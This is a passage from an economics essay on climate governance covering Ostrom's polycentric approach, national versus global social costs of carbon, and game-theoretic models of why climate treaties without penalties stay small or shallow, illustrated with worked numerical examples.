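Whether governments share norms strong enough to make up for this is disputed. Singleton and Taylor, two critics quoted by Cox and colleagues, attribute the villages' success to their being a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and see the design principles as a result of that. Villagers farmed beside the same neighbors all their lives and expected their grandchildren to do so too. Countries also last, and they need one another's goodwill on trade and defense, so a reputation for breaking promises could hurt them. But presidents and ministers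 leave office. Nearly every country submits a climate pledge, which suggests some shared norm, but the norm is weak, because the United States, the second-largest emitter, has left the Paris Agreement twice without any obvious punishment.

Governments make their own climate rules, but each may have too much say, because UN climate conferences decide by consensus. Ostrom reports that Swiss villages that required unanimity were slower to adapt their rules than villages that didn't. The collapse of the Antalya pact is consistent with that finding. Climate disputes are even harder to settle. Valencia's water court has met on Thursdays for centuries and rules on the spot. By contrast, the International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

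Climate governance already has nested layers, from the UN convention down through the European Union, national governments and provinces to cities. The lower layers depend on permission from higher ones, as the fishers of Mawelle found. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution revoking California's permission to set stricter emission standards for cars than the federal ones.

### The case for many centers

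Ostrom accepted that climate change is a collective action problem but rejected the idea that only a global authority could begin to solve it. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank, and *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she argued for polycentric governance, in which many centers make rules at several levels, from cities to treaties, and no single one is in charge. The other centers could act without waiting for a global treaty.

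Part of her case is that cutting emissions also brings local benefits. *The Challenge of Climate Change* likewise finds smaller external costs within the global one. A city that replaces diesel buses gets cleaner air, and a family that insulates its house pays less for heating. In the two-country game, a cut cost $6 billion and was worth $4 billion to the country that made it. If the same cut also prevents $3 billion worth of lung disease at home, it is worth $7 billion to that country, which then gains even if it acts alone. This argument is sound, and it shows that fewer cuts are subject to the tragedy of the commons than the climate benefits alone would suggest, but it doesn't overcome the tragedy for the rest.

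Ostrom also argued that people are more willing to take responsibility when they can see others doing the same, and that small and medium-sized units, linked by information and monitoring, make this easier. *Encouraging Cooperation in Climate Collective Action Problems* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2024), a review of 272 studies, partly supports this. It recommends dividing people into local groups with their own goals, and reports that people cooperate more under rules they chose together than under the same rules imposed on them. But the results on group size were mixed, and much of the evidence comes from laboratory or online games, often with students.

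The third mechanism is experimentation. When many governments try different policies, they can copy what works and avoid what doesn't. This may be the most important of the three for the climate, because a small jurisdiction that helps make a technology cheap can have an effect far beyond its own emissions. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists competition among decision makers as another advantage. This competition can help or hurt the climate, since cities and provinces also compete to attract cement plants.

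A dispute over groundwater in California shows both the appeal of starting small and a limit of that approach. In 1966 the Mojave Water Agency went to court to settle pumping rights across a desert region, treating its fifteen separate basins as one. Ostrom describes how large and small pumpers, farmers and industry could not agree even on whether the whole region was short of water, and the case stalled in 1974. Nearer Los Angeles, users had negotiated limits one basin at a time. But a basin there could recover even while the Mojave's water table fell, whereas a city that cuts its emissions shares the benefit to the climate with everyone else.

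### What cities, provinces and companies have added

The most common objection is leakage, which means emissions move elsewhere. If a city's carbon tax drives a foundry into the next county, the city's emissions fall without reducing the world's. Leakage can also happen under a well-designed national policy. Suppose a country caps emissions from its power stations at 100 million tons a year and lets them trade permits. If one city saves enough electricity to avoid a million tons, power stations can sell the spare permits to others that then emit the same amount, unless the government cancels the permits. Ostrom herself listed leakage and free riding among the problems of local action.

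Double counting makes the total look larger than it is. When a Danish utility replaces a coal boiler with a heat pump, the utility, the city, Denmark and the European Union may all count the same tons toward their targets. *For COPs to Deliver on Climate Goals, National Ambition Must be Met* (Doust, 2026) argues that whether a country reaches its target depends on its cities and regions. *The Case for National-Subnational Collaboration in Clean Energy and Zero Waste* (Ascher, 2026) similarly finds that the speed of the transition depends on how well national and local governments work together. If both are right, much local action is how countries meet their pledges and should not be counted in addition to them.

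Most of the recent figures count targets. *Some 95% of new city climate targets set in the last decade* (Wright, 2026) cites the Global Covenant of Mayors, an alliance of more than 14,000 cities and local governments, as saying that 58 percent of its members have set stronger targets than their national governments. These numbers come from the alliance itself and cover only places that chose to join. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) covers large emitters, including those that have made no pledge. It finds net-zero targets in 212 of 722 states and regions, 331 of 1,185 cities and 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies. All three numbers have more than doubled since 2020, but new target-setting has stalled.

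Net-zero targets are also concentrated in rich countries. In the G7, 68 percent of large cities have one, compared with 5 percent in low-income countries. Only 11 percent of companies with net-zero targets meet all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum standards for credibility. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, more have weakened or dropped their targets than have strengthened them, and most of the retreats date from 2024 or later.

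None of these counts measures how many tons cities, provinces and companies have cut beyond what national policies would have achieved. UNEP's path for staying below 2°C requires the world to emit about 6.4 gigatons less in 2030 than it did in 2025. Counting targets can't show how much of this reduction will come from local action, because several targets may include the same ton and some cuts may be offset by higher emissions elsewhere.

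## Why a state acting alone cuts too little

In the two-country game, each country could make one cut of a fixed size or none, but real governments choose how much to cut. Fixing leaky gas pipes is cheap, closing coal plants early costs more, and making steel without coal costs more still. Where would a government stop if it counted only its own citizens' gains?

The social cost of carbon, written γ (gamma), is the money value of the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, now and in the future. A state's share of that damage is θ (theta), so each ton that anyone cuts saves the state θγ. If γ is $200 and θ is 10 percent, each ton cut saves the state $20. The state therefore gains from every cut at home that costs less than $20 a ton and loses from every cut that costs more. A carbon tax of $20 a ton would bring about the cuts that benefit the state, since firms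 and households would make the cuts that are cheaper than paying the tax. The world as a whole, however, would gain from every cut that costs less than $200 a ton.

### Ten equal states

Suppose the world consists of ten such states, each emitting 4 gigatons a year. In each state, the first ton costs nothing to cut, and the cost of cutting the next ton rises steadily, by $100 for every gigaton already cut. Acting alone, each state stops at 0.2 gigatons, because the next ton would then cost $20. The best cut for all ten together is 2 gigatons each, at which point the next ton would cost $200.

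| | Each state cuts 0.2 gigatons | Each state cuts 2 gigatons |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the world | $400 billion | $4,000 billion |
| Cost to the world | $20 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Net gain to the world | $380 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Net gain to each state | $38 billion | $200 billion |

Each state makes 10 percent of the best cut, and together they get 19 percent of the possible gain. The share of the gain is larger because states cut the cheapest tons first. If every state makes a fraction x of the best cut, the benefit is proportional to x and the cost to x². At the best cut, the benefit is twice the cost, so the states get 2x − x² of the possible gain. With x = 0.1, that is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19.

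Like Anna on the pasture, a state gains by breaking a promise to cut its emissions. If it goes from cutting 2 gigatons back to cutting 0.2, it saves $198 billion and loses only $36 billion in benefits.

### States of different sizes

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out the same result for states of any size. (William Nordhaus shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018 for bringing climate change into models of economic growth.) A state's welfare in his model is its output, less what it spends on abatement, less the damage it suffers:

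W = θQ − αμ²θQ − γθE

Here Q is world output, E is world emissions, σ is emissions per dollar of output, μ is the fraction of its own emissions that the state cuts, and α sets how expensive cutting is. The state's share of world output, θ, is also its share of the damage. At the margin, raising μ costs the state 2αμθQ and avoids σθQ tons of emissions. Avoiding a ton is worth γ to the world, but only θγ to the state. Setting the state's marginal cost equal to its marginal benefit gives μ = θ × γσ/2α. The best fraction for the world is γσ/2α, so each state makes only a share θ of the cut that would be best for the world and sets a carbon price of θγ.

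Nordhaus calculates the world's average price by weighting each state's price by its size, which gives γ times the sum of every state's θ². That sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For ten equal states it is 10 × 0.1², or 10 percent. Large states count for much more than small ones. A state with a quarter of world output adds 6.25 percentage points to the index, while a state with 1 percent adds a hundredth of a point. Using countries' actual GDPs, Nordhaus gets an index of about 12 percent, so states acting alone would set an average carbon price of about 12 percent of the efficient one. His more detailed model with 12 regions gives 11 percent. With his cost curve, a price at 12 percent of the efficient level secures a little over a fifth of the possible gain.

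In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the global social cost of carbon at $190 a ton, or about $240 in 2026 dollars, according to Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Twelve percent of $240 is about $29.

The 12 percent figure assumes that states differ only in size, with the same emissions per dollar of output and the same fraction of output lost to warming. But some countries' share of emissions is much larger than their share of the damage. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other* reports that a 2018 study by Ricke and colleagues found China's share of emissions to be four times its share of the damage, while the reverse was true of India. China would add about 9 points to the average if its share of the damage matched its 29.5 percent of emissions, but only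 about 2 if it bore a quarter as much. Using unequal shares, Ricke and colleagues calculated that countries pricing carbon at its cost to themselves would take account of only about 5 percent of the damage they do worldwide.

### Cutting too little, cutting less and waiting for others

The model supports the claim that states together cut less than would be best for them all, which economists call underprovision. This doesn't depend on any state watching what the others do. In the example with ten states, cutting a ton is worth $20 to each state whether the other nine cut everything or nothing, so each cuts 0.2 gigatons either way. The same is true in Nordhaus's equation, because each ton emitted does the same damage however many others are emitted.

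People often confuse the claim that a state acting alone cuts too little with the claim that when one state cuts more, others cut less. The second claim treats cuts as strategic substitutes, and it follows if damage is convex, meaning that each further ton does more harm than the last. When others cut, the world warms less, the next ton does less harm, and a state has less reason to avoid emitting it.

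The reaction may be small, however. In the example with ten states, suppose that cutting another ton is worth $20 to each state when the world cuts 2 gigatons, and $1 less for each additional gigaton. If one state cuts an extra gigaton, each of the others cuts about 9 million tons less, and the nine together undo about 8 percent of its effort. On the pasture, Anna's neighbors undid about 90 percent of hers. The difference arises because abatement gets more expensive as a state does more of it. When a state cuts a little less, the cost of cutting another ton falls noticeably, so it soon stops reducing its cuts, whereas an extra animal always costs a herder the same $20.

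For the climate, the value of cutting a ton of emissions also changes slowly. Many models assume that damage rises with the square of warming, so the harm from each additional ton is proportional to warming. If other countries avoided 200 gigatons, about five years of the world's emissions, and lowered peak warming from 2.6 to 2.5°C, a state would gain about 4 percent less from cutting its own next ton. Linear damage is therefore a fair approximation over a few years. It would not be if damage jumped beyond some threshold, because one state's cuts could then determine whether the world crosses it.

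The opposite reaction, cutting more when others do, is the conditional cooperation that Ostrom saw in villages. A politician who says that America should do nothing until China acts is appealing to it, but the one-state model doesn't support this argument. If damage is linear, China's inaction doesn't change the value of an American cut, and if damage is convex, it makes the cut more valuable. The politician may still have a reason that the model leaves out, such as fairness, fear of losing factories to China, or the hope of getting something in exchange for American cuts.

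States can cut emissions too little whether they respond to larger cuts by others by cutting less, cutting more, or not changing their own cuts. So if governments do not reduce their efforts when others increase theirs, that would count against the claim that cuts are strategic substitutes, but not against the rest of the model.

### What a ton costs the country that emits it

Economists call θγ the national social cost of carbon. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, describe it as the harm a country does to itself. The US government used it as official policy during President Trump's first term, when the EPA counted only damage within the United States. The EPA also gave less weight to future damage, and together these changes reduced the official figure from $43 a ton to between $3 and $5. In Trump's second term, the White House told agencies in a memorandum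 to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute requires it.

Estimates of θ for the United States are reasonably close together. Ricke and colleagues put it at about 12 percent. Figures in Hwang and Tol's *National social cost of carbon* (2025), which models 198 countries, imply 14 percent. A study of past damage led by the economist Marshall Burke gives a higher share, but still finds that most of the harm fell abroad. According to Impakter's *The Social Cost of Carbon*, the study found that American emissions since 1990 had done about $10.2 trillion of harm by 2020, roughly 30 percent of it within the United States.

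They agree much less about γ. Hwang and Tol add up the effects of warming on farming, heating, disease, storms, water, sea level and several other things. In their reference case, a ton costs China $3.90, Russia $1.80, the United States $1.20 and the world as a whole $8.40. When they put less weight on the present, the American figure rises to $3.80. When they replace their sector-by-sector calculation with different single formulas for total damage, the world total ranges from $1.10 to $189.20.

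Studies even disagree about which countries a further ton of carbon dioxide harms most. In Hwang and Tol's model, India gains because the boost to crop growth outweighs the other effects, while Russia loses because its water resources dry up. Ricke and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in 2018, with India among the biggest losers and Russia a likely winner. Agarwala and Tol argue that the 2018 study used a faulty model that exaggerates damage in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. Their own estimates are very low, about $2 per ton of carbon dioxide for the whole world, mainly because they assume that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer.

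These estimates do not predict climate policy well. Physics World's *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers* quotes Ricke and colleagues' observation that northern Europe and Canada led on climate policy although warming might benefit them, while the United States and India lagged behind although they had the most to lose. Agarwala and Tol note that the EU's carbon price is far above their estimates of national costs and has had no discernible effect on economic growth. If their estimates are right, European governments are doing much more than the model of a self-interested state predicts. But governments can hardly act on an estimate when economists dispute whether it is positive or negative, so the mismatch is weak evidence against the model.

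Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) report higher figures for the United States in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*. Most of them work at the EPA, though they do not speak for it. They reran published studies of how temperature affects national output, using the same assumptions about population, climate and the weight of future damage for each. Studies in which a hot year slows growth only temporarily gave a cost to the United States of $10 to $65 for a ton emitted in 2030. Adding deaths from temperature changes and wildfire smoke, which account for about $35 a ton, raised the range to $46 to $99. The figures still leave out the loss of ecosystems and deaths from many other kinds of extreme weather.

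### Could large economies gain by cutting alone?

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that γ is several times higher than other economists think. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its warm and cool years. Bilal and Känzig instead used swings in the global average temperature, which come from volcanoes, the solar cycle and El Niño (an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific). In data on 173 countries since 1960, they found that a temporary rise, scaled up to 1°C, lowers world output per person by as much as 14 percent six years later. They calculate that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower world output by more than 20 percent, whereas earlier studies imply 1 to 3 percent.

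In a 2026 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bilal and Känzig use global temperature to estimate that each ton of emissions costs the world $1,207, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $399 to $2,015. The same method applied to local temperature gives $149. They explain the difference by arguing that droughts, storms and heat waves depend more on the oceans and the global climate than on whether the country they hit is having a warm year. Four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the effect of global temperature.

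In a shorter companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) applied this to a government that ignores other countries' gains. They estimate that each ton emitted costs the United States $226 and the EU $216. When damage is based on local temperature, the figures are $22 and $28. They then compared the higher values with a cost curve for decarbonizing the American economy by 2050, drawn up for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Because many of the cuts come later, the values fall to $182 and $174. At those values, the United States would do best to decarbonize 86 percent of its economy and the EU 84 percent, even without any promise from other countries.

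Their cost curve is close to a straight line, so the best cuts in the $50 and $100 rows are estimated by interpolation.

| Value to the United States of avoiding a ton | Share of the economy worth decarbonizing alone |
|---|---|
| $0 | 23% |
| $18 | 30% |
| $50 | about 40% |
| $100 | about 58% |
| $182 | 86% |

The first row covers changes that save money even if climate damage is ignored. The ten-state example did not include such changes, and every ton cut after the first had a cost.

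On Bilal and Känzig's figures, the United States bears only about 17 percent of the damage from a ton, so it still has an incentive to free ride. That incentive matters less, though, because most of the cuts on the curve cost less than the American share of the damage alone. For smaller countries it matters as much as ever. A country with 1 percent of the damage would value cutting a ton at about $12, even if that ton did $1,207 of damage worldwide. The European figure also treats 28 countries, including the UK, as a single decision maker. Germany has about a fifth of the group's output, so alone it would value cutting a ton at a little over $40. The EU can act like a large state only because its members have already agreed to make climate policy together.

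The weakest step in Bilal and Känzig's argument is using the effects of natural temperature swings to estimate the effects of decades of warming. Trembath and Brown, responding to the first draft in *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, pointed out that these swings are only about a tenth of a degree. The method treats them as equivalent to a lasting rise. El Niño brings drought to Indonesia and floods to Peru by moving warm water and changing the winds. If the droughts and floods harm the economy, the method wrongly attributes that harm to the small rise in average temperature that accompanies El Niño.

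In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) retested Bilal and Känzig's study and two others. In a summary of the paper, Curtin says that the results for 173 countries, which Bilal and Känzig used to set their damage figures, are sensitive to El Niño. The results for 43 countries since 1860 hold up better but leave out many of the countries most sensitive to climate. Bilal and Känzig say that they get similar estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. Kopits and colleagues left the study out of their comparison because it uses a single worldwide temperature series, which makes it harder to rule out the effects of other things that changed at the same time, such as recessions. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, but concede that no set of checks is complete.

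Bilal and Känzig's estimate also implies that world output per person would now be more than 20 percent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that such a large loss could go unnoticed because it built up in small steps, which ordinary booms and slumps concealed. This is possible, but it means there is no simple way to check the estimate against experience.

Curtin and Burgess doubt that anyone can reliably estimate climate damage from past national output. El Salvador and Iraq have the same average temperature, but output tends to rise with temperature in one and fall in the other. A few economic disasters that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years, such as the Rwandan genocide, can also strongly affect the global results. In one well-known study, dropping six observations out of more than 6,000 weakened the estimated effect by about a quarter. Pielke (2026),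 in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, goes further and denies that average temperature and GDP have any stable relationship. He prefers damage estimates built up sector by sector, where the reader can see what is supposed to cause the harm. But those estimates leave out any harm that nobody has measured yet, so a low total is not reassuring. Curtin and Burgess still accept that carbon emissions do harm and that some efforts to cut them bring economic benefits.

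The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research center at a French business school, values Bilal and Känzig's work as a test of whether studies of local temperature miss shocks that hit every country at once. That seems fair, and the evidence doesn't yet justify treating $226 as the American figure. The criticism of output studies also applies to part of Kopits and colleagues' range, but not to the roughly $35 attributed to deaths. Several tens of dollars is therefore a reasonable guess for the United States. If that is right, the country, acting alone, would gain by decarbonizing perhaps 40 to 50 percent of its economy, well short of what the world needs but far more than a self-interested state would do in the ten-state example.

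### Cleaner air

Ostrom pointed out that cutting carbon also brings local benefits such as cleaner air. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) notes that these benefits often come quickly, whereas the climate benefit is slow. When the local benefits are large enough for every country to gain by cutting alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes what game theorists call a harmony game.

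Cutting emissions can bring large local benefits. In 2014 Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated how high a carbon price the twenty largest emitters should set for their own sake, ignoring climate benefits. The average was $57.50 a ton, mostly because the price would reduce deaths from coal pollution and partly because it would reduce traffic. Such prices would have cut those countries' emissions by 13.5 percent. The prices varied greatly between countries, because a coal plant upwind of a crowded city harms many more people than one in a desert.

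A self-interested state sets a carbon price of θγ + s, where s is the side benefit from each ton it cuts. In the ten-state example, a side benefit of $30 per ton raises the price from $20 to $50, and each state cuts 0.5 gigatons instead of 0.2. But the best price for the world also rises by $30, from $200 to $230, and the best cut per state rises from 2 gigatons to 2.3, so each state still falls short by 1.8 gigatons. Side benefits lead states to cut more without a treaty, but they don't reduce what a treaty could add unless states start to run out of emissions to cut.

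Governments can also clean the air without cutting carbon. From the mid-2000s, China reduced its sulfur dioxide emissions by more than two thirds, largely by fitting scrubbers to coal plants, while its carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Once a plant has a scrubber, closing it saves fewer lives, so cutting another ton of carbon dioxide brings a smaller side benefit.

### Cheaper solar, wind and batteries

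Falling costs have probably done more than side benefits to change what a self-interested government would do. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 percent less than in 2010. New onshore wind cost 3.4 cents, about 70 percent less. The cost of large battery installations fell by about 93 percent over the same period. Of the renewable capacity added in 2024, 91 percent produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant would have.

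That comparison depends on the coal plant being new. Suppose that a megawatt-hour costs $70 from a new coal plant and $50 from solar panels with enough battery storage to make them reliable. A coal plant emits about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a government that needs more electricity saves $20 for every ton it avoids by choosing solar. If the coal plant already exists, the construction money is already spent, and running the plant may cost only $30 per megawatt-hour. Replacing it with solar then costs $20 for each ton avoided. That is just worthwhile for a state that values each avoided ton at $20, but not for a smaller state, which values it less. Cheap solar can therefore cover most of the growth in a country's demand for electricity while its old coal plants keep running.

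On Bilal and Känzig's 2021 cost curve, decarbonizing 23 percent of the American economy would pay for itself even without counting climate damage. That share is probably higher now because solar panels and batteries have become cheaper, although higher interest rates have pushed it down.

One state's effort can also lead the others to cut more by improving technology. Suppose that a government's spending on research and early purchases halves the cost of cutting emissions everywhere. In the ten-state example, the cost of the next ton now rises by $50 for each gigaton cut, and every state doubles its cut from 0.2 gigatons to 0.4 without a treaty. But that government gets only a tenth of the climate benefit, so on climate grounds alone it will still spend too little. Germany and China did spend heavily on solar power, but China in particular also hoped to sell panels abroad.

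### Which cuts still pose a dilemma

The cuts that pay for themselves nationally now include much of the new electricity supply in sunny and windy countries, electric vehicles for many drivers, insulation in cold houses, and the repair of gas leaks where the company can sell the gas it saves. Closing old coal plants near large cities often pays for itself too because of the deaths it prevents. A government that neglects these cuts is hurting its own citizens, and the tragedy of the commons can't explain that neglect.

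Whether a cut costing roughly $20 to $100 a ton is worthwhile depends on which country makes it. Replacing a fairly young coal plant that already has scrubbers may be worthwhile for the United States, China or the EU, if damage is as high as Kopits and colleagues' upper estimates. It is not worthwhile for a country that bears half a percent of the world's damage, which gains only $1.20 from each ton it cuts, using the EPA's world figure of $240. Countries outside the six largest emitters produce 38 percent of the world's emissions, so this reasoning applies to a large part of the problem even if each of the six would gain by acting alone.

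The most expensive cuts pose a dilemma for every country. Making steel and cement without emissions, clean fuel for long flights, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, can all cost well over $100 a ton. On Bilal and Känzig's cost curve, direct air capture costs more than $240 a ton. Even if a ton of carbon dioxide does the United States $226 of harm, the country would lose by paying for direct air capture alone, though the world would gain several times the cost. At $240 a ton, removing the 320 gigatons on UNEP's path back to 1.5°C would cost about $77 trillion, or roughly $1 trillion a year until 2100, although planting trees and other methods can remove some of it more cheaply.

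## Why treaties without penalties stay small or shallow

States could still agree to make these costly cuts, each in return for cuts by the others. In the ten-state example, the best treaty would raise each state's net gain from $38 billion to $200 billion. Companies in that position would sign a contract that a court would enforce, but states have no such court. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency), the economist Scott Barrett (1995) notes that the International Court of Justice cannot make an accused state defend itself or a guilty one bear its punishment. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

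### Three members at most

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied which treaties meet this standard. In the simplest version of his model, each state first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the cuts that are best for the coalition as a whole, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself. The coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

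Suppose there are n identical states. Each gains b from every ton cut anywhere and pays ca²/2 to cut a tons itself, so its next ton costs ca. A state outside the treaty cuts until its next ton costs b, so it cuts b/c tons. A treaty coalition of m states counts the gains of all its members, so each member cuts until its next ton costs mb. Each member therefore cuts mb/c tons, an amount that rises with the number of members.

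Now suppose one member leaves. Reducing its own cut from mb/c to b/c saves it (m² − 1)b²/2c, but it loses (m − 1)b²/c because the world is now cutting fewer tons. The members left behind have one state fewer to care about, so each of them cuts b/c less. That costs the leaver another (m − 1)b²/c. Staying pays only if the two losses are at least as large as the saving:

2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2, or m² − 4m + 3 ≤ 0

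The second expression factors into (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only when m is between 1 and 3. No coalition of more than three countries is stable, because the saving from leaving grows with the square of m, while the losses grow only linearly.

In the ten-state example, b is $20 a ton and b/c is 0.2 gigatons.

| Members | Cut by each member (gigatons) | World's total cut (gigatons) | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
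|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 | – | $38 billion |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | $40 billion | $46 billion |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | $46 billion | $62 billion |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4.4 | $56 billion | $86 billion |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | $70 billion | $118 billion |
| 8 | 1.6 | 13.2 | $136 billion | $262 billion |
| 9 | 1.8 | 16.4 | $166 billion | $326 billion |
| 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 | $200 billion | – |

A third state gets $46 billion whether it joins the first two or stays out. A fourth would get $56 billion by joining and $62 billion by staying out, so coalitions of two and three are both stable. If all ten signed, the first to leave would raise its payoff from $200 billion to $326 billion. In units of b/c, the world cuts 10 with no treaty, 16 with three members and 100 with full cooperation.

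Harstad points out in *On International Cooperation* (2024) that the result does not depend on b or c. Worse damage makes membership more valuable but also more demanding, because members then cut more. The number of states doesn't matter either. With 200 equal states, the treaty still has three members and raises the world's total cut from 200 units to 206.

The outcome is a little better if several treaties can exist at once. Nordhaus finds that ten identical states would pair off into five coalitions of two, which doubles the average carbon price to a fifth of the efficient price. States of different sizes would pair with the partner nearest in size, and he suggests the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

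### Large treaties that change little

About 150 countries signed the climate convention in 1992, far more than three. Barrett asked in his FAO report whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or "merely codify the non-cooperative outcomes".

His own answer was close to the second. He also tried a version of the model in which each further ton cut brings less benefit than the last. The stable coalition can then include anywhere from no states to all of them, depending on the model's parameters, but when many states share the resource, most of them join only if full cooperation would add very little to what they would do separately. Suppose abatement were so cheap that ten states acting separately would make 99 percent of all the cuts that bring any benefit, and 99.9 percent if they cooperated. They could safely sign a treaty to make the extra cuts, since it would cost each of them almost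 nothing.

Barrett's equations allowed a state to cut more than it emits, which led to a dispute about the larger coalitions in his model. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza recount the dispute in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*. In 2006, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis considered only cases in which every state still emits something, and found that no stable coalition had more than four members. But Rubio and Ulph found that larger coalitions could be stable if some states' emissions fell to zero.

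In the later paper, Diamantoudi and colleagues let states choose separately how much to emit and how much to clean up. Large coalitions form in two situations. In the first, cleaning up is cheap and states would do nearly as much without a treaty. In the second, cleaning up is expensive but damage is very high, and the treaty would require negative net emissions, which Diamantoudi and colleagues call impossible. A single country could achieve them by planting forests or paying for direct air capture, but the expense would hardly attract members. The dispute has changed estimates of how many members a treaty might have much more than estimates of what a large treaty could achieve.

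*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) disputes the more general claim that states cooperate least when cooperation is worth most, although the claim holds in one of the paper's examples. Suppose each state can make one fixed cut in emissions, which costs it $5.8 billion and is worth $0.5 billion to every state. Twelve is the smallest group that gains by cutting, and it is stable because if one member left, the other eleven would stop cutting. If the damage from emissions doubles, so that each cut is worth $1 billion to every state, the stable group shrinks to six.

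In Karp and Sakamoto's other example, the coalition grows toward full membership as the cost curve flattens, but the curve has to be very flat. By their formula, a coalition of five requires that when a state doubles its cut, the cost of cutting one more ton rises by only 7 percent. The American cost curve that Bilal and Känzig used is close to a straight line, which gives a coalition of three. Karp and Sakamoto are right that treaties without penalties don't always stay small or shallow, but climate treaties without penalties probably do.

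Barrett tested the theory against real treaties in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a later chapter of the FAO report. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned the hunting of fur seals at sea. Seals breed on American and Russian territory, so those two countries gave the others a share of their yearly harvest of pelts. If one party broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice to end the treaty. Ending it would have hurt all four, and the treaty succeeded. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 members when Barrett wrote, but it required little more than a national office that could certify plants and control imports of them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has many members and demanding terms, but it restricts trade with countries outside it.

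### Punishments that hurt the punisher

States decide only once in the participation game, but governments meet every year, so they can threaten to stop cutting if somebody cheats. Suppose the ten states agree to cut 2 gigatons each in every round, and to return permanently to 0.2 gigatons if anyone falls short. A state that cheats gains $162 billion in the first round, while the others still comply, but loses $162 billion in every later round because it gets $38 billion instead of $200 billion. Cheating therefore brings no overall gain to a state that values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

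Harstad derives the same threshold of one half for a coalition of any size. If a round lasts five years, that threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 15 percent a year, and few governments borrow at rates that high. A minister who expects to leave office in three years may be less patient. The critical rate also falls to about 7 percent if it takes ten years to notice cheating and respond. Even so, these figures suggest that impatience alone would not cause a treaty to fail.

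The other states may not carry out the threat. To punish one cheat, the other nine would each have to give up $162 billion a round, forever. The cheat can propose that everyone drop the punishment and start again, and all ten would gain by agreeing. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. In his FAO report, Barrett therefore requires a treaty to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the states would not all prefer to call off the punishment. Treaties that pass this test may fall short of full cooperation however patient the states are.

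*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that, under this stricter rule, full cooperation can fail with as few as three states for some problems but hold among 200 for others. The two-country game shows why. Each cut costs the country making it $6 billion and is worth $4 billion to each country, so each gains $2 billion when both cut. If B cheats and must make up for it by cutting alone for one round, A gains $4 billion in that round instead of $2 billion, so A has no reason to forgive B.

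With a third identical country, each gets 6 when all three cut. If B cheats and the other two stop cutting while B cuts to make amends, each of the two gets only 4, so they would rather forgive B at once. In a larger group, the same punishment still gives each punisher only 4, the value to it of one country's cut, so it is worth carrying out only if each state gains no more than 4 from full cooperation. This fits Barrett's conclusion that about 200 states can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

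Barrett also concluded that deterring states from staying out is the main difficulty, and making members comply is secondary. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder, because others keep cutting emissions until they discover the cheating. In the ten-state example, a state gains $162 billion in a round by cheating unnoticed, but $126 billion a year by leaving openly, because the others then cut a little less. But a penalty for cheating does little if the cheat can leave before it applies, as Canada did under Kyoto, so a treaty has to deter states from staying out in any case.

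### Five ways to make leaving cost more

Several later models allow large treaties without tariffs or other outside penalties. In each, a state that leaves or cheats loses more than it does in Barrett's participation game, where the remaining members respond only by cutting emissions slightly less.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, found a punishment that the punishers would like. They call it Linear Compensation. A state that falls short in one round owes more in the next, and the others owe correspondingly less:

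new obligation = agreed target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

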